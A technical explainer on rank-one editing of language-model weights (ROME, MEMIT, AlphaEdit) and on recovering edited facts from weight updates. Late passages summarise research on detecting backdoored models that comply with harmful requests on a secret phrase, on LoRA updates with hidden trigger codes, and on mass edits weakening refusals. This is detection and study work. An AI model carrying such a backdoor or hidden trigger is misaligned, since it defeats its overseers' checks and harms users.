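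The values were harder to interpret. In the first ten layers, the top token in a neuron's value almost never matched the word that followed its strongest trigger. In later layers the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least two-thirds of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction.

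Meng and colleagues instead treat W₂ as a whole. Their key is the full list of neuron activations that enters W₂, and their value is the vector that W₂ returns. Their project page describes individual memories as rank-one slices of parameter space. The arithmetic is the same in both readings, because W₂k is the sum of the columns of W₂ weighted by the entries of k. The readings differ in what counts as one memory. The outer product vkᵀ changes one column of W₂ for each active neuron, which can mean hundreds of columns. The two readings would coincide if only one neuron were active.

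The per-neuron reading remains useful for interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the features from this reading with those of trained dictionaries. For editing, the whole-matrix reading has the advantage of not requiring us to find the right neuron first.

### ROME's three steps

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer and token for ROME's edit. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring some of the original internal vectors, and measured how much of the probability returned. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs in ten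 consecutive middle layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They therefore edited W₂ at the subject's last token, in layer 18 of 48.

The edit itself has three steps.

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on the subject with short random texts in front of it, record the input to W₂ at the subject's last token, and average the results to get k. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on Meng and colleagues' main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
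2. **Find the value.** Replace the output of W₂ at that token with an adjustable vector, and use Adam to find the vector v\* that makes the model give the new answer. The loss is −log p(new answer | prompt), plus a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". The weights stay fixed during this search.
3. **Insert the pair.** Writing W for W₂, add

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

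The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired output and the current one. Meng and colleagues estimated C, the input second-moment matrix, from 100,000 input activations collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The scale of C has no effect on the update, because doubling C halves both C⁻¹k and the denominator of Λ.

To derive the formula, they assume that W is already the best least-squares memory for some set of keys K and values V, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Requiring the new matrix Ŵ to return v\* for the key k adds one term to this equation:

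ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves ΔW KKᵀ = Λkᵀ. With C = KKᵀ, this gives ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and the requirement Ŵk = v\* then determines Λ.

The formula holds even though pretraining doesn't literally solve a least-squares problem. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the change to W that makes the layer return v\* for k while altering its outputs for typical inputs as little as possible on average. The solution is the same update, whatever W was before.

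### The same update as a gradient step

Meng and colleagues do not describe ROME as gradient descent, but the connection follows from their formula in a few lines. Hold v\* fixed and take half the squared gap, ½‖Wk − v\*‖², as the loss. The error at the output is Wk − v\* and the input is k, so the gradient is the outer product

(Wk − v\*)kᵀ.

Now multiply it on the right by C⁻¹. Because C is symmetric, kᵀC⁻¹ is the same as (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, and a descent step of size η becomes

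ΔW = η(v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

This step changes the output for k by η(kᵀC⁻¹k)(v\* − Wk). The new output equals v\* exactly when η = 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and with that step size the update is the same as ROME's.

Multiplying a gradient by a matrix before taking the step is a form of preconditioning. K-FAC applies the inverse of the same matrix C to the input side of its gradients. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduces the ROME edit to (v\* − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖², a single plain gradient step after which the layer maps k to v\*.

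The loss in this derivation is the distance to v\*, not the model's prediction loss. The search for v\* connects the two. Suppose it starts from the current output Wk, counts only the prediction loss and takes a single step of plain gradient descent. The search then moves from Wk to Wk − ηδ. Inserting that value gives

ΔW = −ηδ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which has the same output factor as the ordinary gradient at that token, but C⁻¹k in place of x. In practice ROME runs Adam for up to 20 steps and includes the penalty, so v\* − Wk can point in a different direction from −δ.

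| | Gradient step on one prompt | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outer products | One per token | One, for the subject's last token |
| Input factor | x | C⁻¹k, with k averaged over several texts |
| Output factor | −δ, from one backward pass | v\* − Wk, from up to 20 search steps |
| Size of the step | Set by the learning rate | Just enough to make the output for k equal v\* |

### What C⁻¹ does

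A plain gradient step sized to make the layer output v\* for the edited key k and ROME's update both have the form (v\* − Wk)uᵀ, where u·k = 1, so both produce v\* for that key. For another input x, the output changes by (u·x)(v\* − Wk), so u·x measures how strongly the edit affects x. The average of (u·x)² over typical inputs is uᵀCu, which measures the expected interference with the layer's existing behavior.

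Suppose half of a layer's inputs are (2, 1) and half are (2, −1). Then C is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Let the edited key be k = (1, 1). The plain step uses u = k/‖k‖² = (0.5, 0.5). For ROME, C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, so u = (0.2, 0.8). The table shows the shift in each output as a multiple of v\* − Wk.

| Input | Plain gradient step | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
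| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average squared shift for the two typical inputs | 1.25 | 0.8 |

No other choice of u with u·k = 1 brings the average below 0.8, but ROME still disturbs some inputs more than the plain step does. For the input (0, 1), the shift is 0.8 with ROME and 0.5 with the plain step. ROME reduces interference along common input directions by allowing more along rare ones.

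This trade is worthwhile because the inputs to a layer tend to resemble one another. Suppose every input is the sum of a shared average vector m and a text-specific part unrelated to m. The dot product of any two inputs then includes ‖m‖², even if the texts are unrelated, so a plain gradient step about the Space Needle shifts the layer's output for almost every text. Since C is the average of xxᵀ without the mean subtracted, m is a direction with a large eigenvalue in C. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the part of k along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this as suppressing directions crowded with existing keys and amplifying sparse ones. The edit therefore contains C⁻¹k instead of k, which makes it harder to read the subject back from the weights.

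This may be partly why ROME disturbed neighbouring prompts much less than forward pass shifting, which leaves the input factor as x, though the two methods also edit different layers and tokens.

An edit carries over to new wordings mostly because the key is taken at the subject's last token, not because of C⁻¹, which limits side effects. In a GPT model, the activations at that token cannot depend on the words that follow, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in" produce exactly the same key. Only words before the subject can change it. For the same reason, the edit changes the layer's output for every question about the Space Needle, including questions about its height or architect. The penalty in the second step is meant to limit this damage.

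### Results from 2022

On 10,000 zsRE questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, 99.6% after fine-tuning, and 99.4% after an edit by a version of MEND trained on zsRE. That version of MEND did better than ROME on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after ROME edits. Meng and colleagues note that accuracy on these facts is a weak test, because the facts were chosen at random, as in MEND's training data.

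They built CounterFact as a harder test. Its neighbourhood prompts ask about subjects that share the original answer, such as other landmarks in the same city. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and a neighbourhood prompt counts as correct if the old answer remains more probable. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
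|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. The scoring here is more lenient than that of Katz and colleagues, who counted only top predictions.

Some edits also affected related text. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it generated text that included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Other edits caused errors that the scores don't measure. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the generated text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's texts with those from the limited form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent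 with the new fact, but less often judged it fluent.

ROME's edits, like MALMEN's, work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same sentence with its subject and object swapped need separate edits. Informal tests on GPT-2 showed the same limitation. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model put the tower in Rome when a prompt named the tower, but a prompt about Rome's sights still brought up the Colosseum. An edit to where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but did change the model's answers about some individual cheeses. We would expect this from the formula, because the edit's effect on an input is proportional to the input's dot product with C⁻¹k. That dot product depends on how the model represents the words in the prompt, and two names for the same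 thing may have quite different representations.

### Editing many facts

ROME inserts one pair at a time, and the damage accumulates. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts a whole batch. Let K hold the new keys as its columns, and let R hold the gaps between the desired outputs and the current ones. The update is

ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

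where λ sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones. This is the least-squares formula that MALMEN later used, except that MALMEN penalizes all directions equally, while MEMIT penalizes changes most in the directions that typical inputs use.

For a single fact with gap r, MEMIT's formula reduces to

ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k).

This is ROME's update with a smaller step, because MEMIT balances fitting the new fact against preserving the old ones, while ROME requires an exact match. With λ = 1, the update would close 56% of the gap in the example above. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order, making a roughly equal share of the change in each and recomputing the activations after each layer.

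After 10,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it did so 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) go further in *AlphaEdit*. Where C⁻¹ shrinks the common directions of k, AlphaEdit removes them completely. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts that the model should keep, finds the directions that these keys hardly use (those with eigenvalues below 0.01), and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. If K_p holds the keys from earlier edits, the update is

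ΔW = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

For a first edit with a single fact, this becomes r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + ‖Pk‖²). An input with no component in the unused directions is orthogonal to Pk, so its output does not change. But if the new key lies entirely in the common directions, Pk = 0 and the edit does nothing.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence. The table uses the same measures as the previous one.

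| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Each test compares only two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%, and the tests can detect little remaining knowledge after the ROME and MEMIT edits here. On GPT-J, however, MEMIT still scored 98.6% on the edited prompts. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score also fell by more than 20 points, despite a proof that it leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only inputs in the directions of the sampled keys, and even for those it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

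Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced most of these results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They found that the method stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and that its advantage was uneven on newer models. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.

One cause of such collapses lies in the value vectors. With C replaced by the identity matrix, Liu and colleagues show that each edit changes the squared norm of W by

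(‖v\*‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. In the experiments, the search produced longer values when the weights were larger, these values enlarged the weights further, and the norm grew roughly exponentially with the number of edits. Rescaling every v\* to a fixed length stopped this growth. After more than 20,000 edits to Llama 3, the rescaled method succeeded on 98.0% of the edited prompts, compared with 66.3% for AlphaEdit.

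Some single ROME edits were also enough to break a model. *Rebuilding ROME*, by Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, traces these failures to irregularities in the original code. With their corrected version, models no longer collapsed during long series of edits.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test the hypothesis that the middle feed-forward layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. They found that edits generalized best at that token and in those layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where they had measured the largest effects with causal tracing. They took this as confirmation of the hypothesis.

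In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where ROME edits succeed. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and edited the fact at those same layers with ROME. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. If editing worked by overwriting a stored fact, it should have worked best where tracing located that fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

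In Hase and colleagues' experiments, ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain at any one layer. But tracing also explained little of the variation when they used fine-tuning, when they measured paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and when the goal was to erase a fact or strengthen it. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

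The formula helps explain why edits succeed in so many places. ROME makes Wk equal v\* in any linear layer, whatever W contained before, so an edit can succeed wherever some v\* leads to the new answer. High success on the edited prompt therefore shows that later layers respond to this layer's output, but not that W held the old fact. The edit also doesn't remove the old fact from other layers, which still contribute to the residual stream. The search finds a v\* strong enough to outweigh those contributions.

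Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured in the original paper that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 can succeed even when the model stores the fact at layer 12. Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing does show where a model's activations carry information about a fact, but that where a change to the weights would be most effective is a different question.

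Better evidence that feed-forward layers supply facts comes from experiments that involve no editing. Kowshik and Feucht describe a 2023 experiment in which switching off the feed-forward outputs in ten layers removed about 88% of the attributes that the model normally retrieves for a subject, while switching off attention removed less than 30%. This supports Meng and colleagues' view of the feed-forward layers as a group but does not locate any individual fact.

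An experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows directly that an edit can succeed where the model has stored nothing relevant. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and found the feed-forward neuron that was least active across a large body of text. He then gave this neuron an association of the form "after A, say B", where A and B were random common tokens. The new row of W₁ makes the neuron respond to A, and the new column of W₂ promotes B. Oskin read both from the model's existing weights, without a search like ROME's for v\*.

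After the edit, B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 in the model's predictions following A. Elsewhere its rank barely changed, from 778 to 782. The model's loss on other text rose from 3.173 to 3.181, which Oskin estimates is a fortieth of the increase caused by getting B into the top ten with a rank-one update. This edit needs no C⁻¹ because the activation function keeps the neuron mostly inactive unless A appears, which prevents most of the interference. But linking one token to another is much easier than changing a fact about a named subject, and Oskin did not test paraphrases of the kind in CounterFact.

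## Can the edited fact be read back from a finished rank-one update?

A finished edit is a good test for methods of reading weight updates, because whoever made the edit knows which subject and answer went into it. How much a reader can recover depends mainly on whether they have the weights from before the edit. A reader who has them can subtract them from the edited weights to get ΔW exactly. Otherwise, the reader must find the change from the sum W + ΔW alone.

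### With the weights from before and after

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the readable edit as a privacy problem. Suppose a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number and then publishes the new weights. The number was hard to find among billions of weights, but the difference between the old and new weights now points to it.

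Their attack works on the input factor. ROME's update is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so its rows are multiples of C⁻¹k, not of the key k. Multiplying on the right by C undoes this:

ΔW C = Λkᵀ.

Every row is now a multiple of k, and the attacker can compare it with the keys of candidate subjects. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In the previous section's example, C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the edited key is (1, 1), and the rows of ΔW are multiples of (0.25, 1). Suppose a second candidate has the key (0, 1). Before multiplication by C, the rows have a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the edited key and 0.97 with the wrong one. After multiplication, the similarities are 1 and 0.71.

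For a batch of facts, MEMIT's update is RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K holds the keys and R the gaps between desired and current outputs. The identity

KᵀC⁻¹(λC + KKᵀ) = (λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)Kᵀ

lets us move the inverse to the other side of Kᵀ, which gives

ΔW C = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ.

Each row is a linear combination of the edited keys. If the keys are linearly independent, and the columns of R are too, the rank of ΔW equals the number of facts N, and the rows of ΔW C span the same space as the keys. The attacker can't separate the individual keys, since the factors of a sum are not unique, but a list of candidates makes that unnecessary. Sun and colleagues take the SVD of ΔW C, collect its N right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix V, and give each candidate key k′ the score

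‖Vᵀk′‖ / ‖k′‖.

The score is 1 if k′ lies in the span of the edited keys and 0 if it is orthogonal to all of them. The attacker guesses the N highest-scoring candidates.

To obtain k′, they put the candidate's name into a stock sentence ("The mother tongue of … is"), run the original model, and record the input to the edited matrix at the name's last token. If the edit covers several layers, they use the lowest edited layer, whose inputs the edit does not affect. The real editing prompt was probably different, but this matters little because the keys for one subject were very similar across ten templates. Recall stayed at 93% or above with each of the five stock sentences they tried.

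AlphaEdit's projection P removes the common directions from each key, and no multiplication can restore them, so the attack instead applies P to the candidates' keys as well and compares what is left.

The table shows the percentage of subjects recovered from batches of 100 edits, with 2,000 candidates. Random guessing would recover 5%. The "outputs" columns are for an attacker who sees only how much the model's predictions about each candidate have changed.

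| Model and editor | CounterFact: weights | CounterFact: outputs | zsRE: weights | zsRE: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95 | 88 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 96 | 86 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 99 | 68 | 99 | 69 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 99 | 45 | 99 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 94 | 59 | 98 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 95 | 51 | 99 | 55 |

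Sun and colleagues report that the attack's recall of edited subjects was above 99% for Llama 3 on CounterFact, and 100% with batches of ten. The attack also found every subject edited with ROME, though each of those figures comes from only five edits. An attacker who knows the subjects can then search for the prompt by ranking 1,000 candidate templates by how much the edit increased the model's certainty. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the true template was in the top 20 at least 94% of the time.

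The attacker needs to know the editing method and have an estimate of C and a list of candidates that includes the answer. The list can be very long. When Sun and colleagues expanded it to ten million names, recall with MEMIT never fell below 93%. The estimate of C can also be rough, since about 100 text samples worked as well as the usual 100,000. This is plausible because the attack multiplies by C without inverting it, so errors in the rare directions have little effect.

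They also prove that the attack returns exactly the right subjects under certain conditions. One condition is that every edited subject's key, taken from the stock sentence, lies closer to the span than every other candidate's key. That is nearly the same as the conclusion, so the evidence that the method works comes mainly from the measured recall.

### Hiding the subject among decoys

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that they call subspace camouflage. For a single fact, it replaces k in the input factor with a mixture k̃ = k + αd, where d is a decoy key from real but unrelated subjects, scaled to the length of k, and α sets the strength. The update becomes

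ΔW = (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k̃)ᵀ / (k̃ᵀC⁻¹k).

The layer still returns v\* for k, but multiplying by C now reveals k̃. In the example, a decoy key of (1, −1) with α = 1 gives k̃ = (2, 0), and the edited subject and the decoy both score 0.71.

This protection increases the disturbance to typical inputs, because it changes the direction of ROME's input factor and the original direction minimizes that disturbance. In the example, the average squared shift for typical inputs rises from 0.8 to 4.

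The next table gives the average rank of the true subjects among the 2,000 candidates for 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact. The average would be 50.5 for a perfect attack and about 1,000 for guessing.

| Strength α | Average rank | Edits that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 95% |
| 1 | 149 | 98% |
| 3 | 206 | 96% |
| 5 | 394 | 96% |
| 7 | 634 | 91% |

The rank at α = 1 is close to 150.5, the value we would get if the 100 decoys took the first 100 places and the true subjects took the next 100. An attacker who kept a longer list might still catch most of the true subjects. Stronger camouflage hides the subjects better but harms the model. At α = 5, the model answered 36% of questions about the decoy subjects correctly, down from 51%, and at α = 7 only 46% of AlphaEdit's edits still worked. For single ROME edits on CounterFact, the true subject still ranked about 17th on average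 at the highest strength tested.

### With only the edited matrix

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) considers someone who downloads a model and suspects it contains a planted falsehood. This person has the edited matrix and the rest of the network, but no original matrix to subtract and no list of suspected facts.

Their method, EditScope, trains the model to decode its own edited matrix. They prepare many versions of W₂, each with one fact changed, and insert them into the model one at a time. Instead of a prompt, the model always receives the same five invented tokens. Training adjusts the other weights in a single layer until the model responds to each matrix with the edit's new answer. They trained the model on 600 matrices from 20 relations, such as citizenship or employer, then tested it on new edits from the same relations and from 11 others. The table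 shows the percentage of edits for which the model named the new answer. "Corrected ROME" is the repaired version from *Rebuilding ROME*.

| Model | ROME: familiar relations | ROME: unseen relations | Corrected ROME: familiar | Corrected ROME: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

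An unseen relation can still have a familiar answer, because several CounterFact relations ask for a city or a country. Building the decoder this way also requires the original weights, because the 600 training matrices are edits of the clean model. Anyone with those weights could instead subtract them from the edited weights.

EditScope recovers the new answer but not the subject. ROME chooses v\* to make the layer's output promote that answer. The relation is harder to identify than the answer. A simple classifier choosing among 30 relations was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

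Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's accuracy mainly to overfitting, meaning that the edit makes the new answer far more probable than an ordinary fact would be. Results for other editors fit this explanation. Accuracy was above 99% for MEND on two GPT models, and 91% and 66% for MEMIT on Qwen and Mistral. It was under 3% for AlphaEdit on both models tested, which they explain by its weaker overfitting. Sun and colleagues recovered at least 95% of the subjects from AlphaEdit's batches of 100 when they had the exact ΔW. The two attacks target different parts of the fact, but the contrast suggests that an AlphaEdit update remains readable and doesn't stand out from the weights it is added to.

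### Removing the edit

Youssef and colleagues also tried to undo ROME edits without knowing what they were. A strong enough edit should dominate the SVD of the edited matrix. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. If an edit adds 10 to the second entry, the singular values become 11 and 3, and the largest component contains the edit. If it adds only 1, the singular values become 3 and 2, and the largest component comes from the original matrix.

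They compared the top component's row directions with those of the true update, which tests only one of the update's two factors. Then they removed the top components one by one and checked whether the model's next token on the edited prompt matched the original model's. The table covers 310 edits.

| Model | Similarity of top component to the update | Old answer back after removing one | Best result | New answer remaining at that point |
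|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87% | 95% (11 removed) | 1% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32% | 80% (14 removed) | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5% | 80% (15 removed) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 32% | 63% (13 removed) | 26% |

In GPT-2 XL, the top component nearly matches the edit. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several components, and the second to fourth resemble it more than the first does. Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of components by checking against the original answers, which an investigator would not have in practice.

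Removing a component also deletes whatever the old matrix held in the same directions. In the small example, removing the component with singular value 11 leaves the second entry at 0 instead of its original 1. This may be one reason the new answer disappears more often than the old one returns. For example, one edit to Llama 3 changed the athlete Tim Tebow's sport to soccer. Before the edit, the model continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After the repair, it continued with "for the New York Jets".

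Edits by AlphaEdit were again much harder to isolate. The best result for Llama 3 was 64%, after removing 2,162 components. That is more than half of the matrix's total, so the result gives almost no information about where the edit was.

Sometimes a reader without the old weights could reconstruct them. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes an attack that recovers a base model's weights from several versions fine-tuned with LoRA. Subtracting the recovered weights from those of each version would then give that version's update.

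### Why a fine-tuning update is harder to read

The span test weakens as the number of examples grows. A hundred MEMIT edits leave a hundred directions in a space of more than ten thousand, so most candidates lie well outside their span. Fine-tuning can involve far more tokens than that space has dimensions, and if their inputs span the whole space, every candidate scores 1. There is also no known formula to invert, because the inputs to most layers change during training and Adam rescales the gradients. Finally, fine-tuning usually changes the weights only modestly, so the update is unlikely to dominate an SVD the way a ROME edit can. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained weights.

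A ROME update is readable because a single fact produced it, but a rank-one update trained on many examples can be hard to read. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that the single pair of directions in a rank-one LoRA update has to carry everything the model learned from the training set. In earlier work that it cites, the activations of such updates were about as hard to tie to one meaning as those of ordinary neurons.

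### Searching for the training texts

The closest counterpart to Sun and colleagues' candidate test comes from Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They have the weights from before and after fine-tuning and ask which texts from a public collection could have caused the change. Their score is the inner product of a text's gradient with the update. For one token and one linear layer this is

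Σᵢⱼ δᵢxⱼΔWᵢⱼ = δᵀ(ΔW x).

ΔW x is the shift in the layer's output for that input, so a strongly negative product means the update helps with this text. The test uses both factors of the candidate's gradient and doesn't require decomposing ΔW.

In one experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium to sort news articles into four topics. They used only last-layer gradients to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a new classifier on the selection. Random passages gave 66% accuracy, and the passages with the best individual scores gave only 48%. The researchers suspect that these passages were too much alike. Choosing passages one by one, so that their summed gradient pointed along the update, raised accuracy to 80%. The model trained on the real articles reached 88%.

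The Wikipedia passages did not include the real training articles, so this experiment shows that an update can guide a search for useful substitutes, but not that it can identify its sources. By Morris and colleagues' measure of shared vocabulary, the selected passages were barely closer to the real articles than random ones were (85% against 82%). Results improved as they mixed a higher proportion of real articles into the collection, but a random selection would then also contain more real articles. In a separate test on Llama 3.2, the search worked best on a model trained with SGD, less well with Adam and worst with AdamW, as we would expect if the optimizer obscures the original gradients.

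### Reading broader changes

Methods that look for a topic or a behaviour have had more success than searches for single examples. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After CLIP was fine-tuned on flower photographs, the top singular vectors of ΔW matched phrases such as "alpine flowers", and across datasets a language model judged most of the vectors relevant to the fine-tuning domain. *WARP* (2026) uses weights to estimate the proportions of different domains in the training data. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a LoRA update does and how well it performs. It first converts the update's two thin matrices to a standard form, so that different factorizations of the same update give the predictor the same input.

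Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the SVD of ΔW to detect hidden behaviour. They take the 20 strongest output-side singular vectors from each matrix that writes into the residual stream, record the range of alignment between these vectors and the model's activations on ordinary text, and flag any input that falls outside that range. Many of their test models had backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when given a secret phrase. The method flagged at least 93% of the responses to such phrases in eight of nine settings and 67% in the other, with false alarms below 1%. When they applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random.

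A backdoor resembles an edit in that one narrow behaviour produces a strong change. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through them and had a language model describe the ten that aligned most and least with each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, against one or two in OLMo and Llama, and Qwen used emoji more often in a follow-up test. But the directions were a poor record of the training data. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, yet no direction received that label. They suggest that including data in training may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Their audit can also find only behaviours that occur in the conversations.

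In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder, as EditScope does, but for fine-tuned behaviour. They made 4,760 rank-one LoRA updates, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic whenever a message began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these updates, so that a model with both the update and the adapter would name the topic when asked. On the remaining 100 updates, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

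The adapter did not transfer to other kinds of update. It scored 1.25 when the task was to give the headlines of news stories that models had been fine-tuned on, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these recovered none of the 100 codes in any of five models. They suggest that a model can name a topic by partly triggering the behaviour, but can find the code only by working backwards from the mechanism that detects it. The attack on MEMIT does not need to work backwards, because it runs every candidate subject forwards through the model and compares the resulting keys with the update.

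## What does K-FAC assume about the two factors, and what does it lose?

Training on a billion tokens gives each linear layer a billion pairs of x and δ, far too many to keep. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) condenses them into two matrices, the average of xxᵀ and the average of δδᵀ. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method to speed up training. Other researchers have since used it to trace a model's answers to training texts and to remove memorized passages from a model's weights. But the two averages lose the information about which x occurred with which δ, which per-example gradients retain.

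### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and curvature is how fast that slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²) for two weights a and b. The slope changes 100 times as fast along a as along b. With a learning rate above 0.02, the weight a overshoots the minimum by more at every step, but at 0.02 the weight b shrinks by only 2% per step. Dividing each part of the gradient by its own curvature takes both weights to the minimum in one step.

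In a network, these curvatures form a matrix called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. It is far too large to compute for most networks, and it can have negative eigenvalues, which would send such a step uphill. Many methods therefore use the Fisher matrix instead. Let g be the gradient of −log p(y | input), with all the weights written as one long vector. The Fisher matrix is

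F = average of ggᵀ,

where the inputs come from the training data and the labels y come from the model's own predictions. For the usual losses, F equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their current values. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ gives the natural gradient. This is the direction that changes the loss most for a given change in the model's predictions, whereas the ordinary gradient does so for a given change in the weights.

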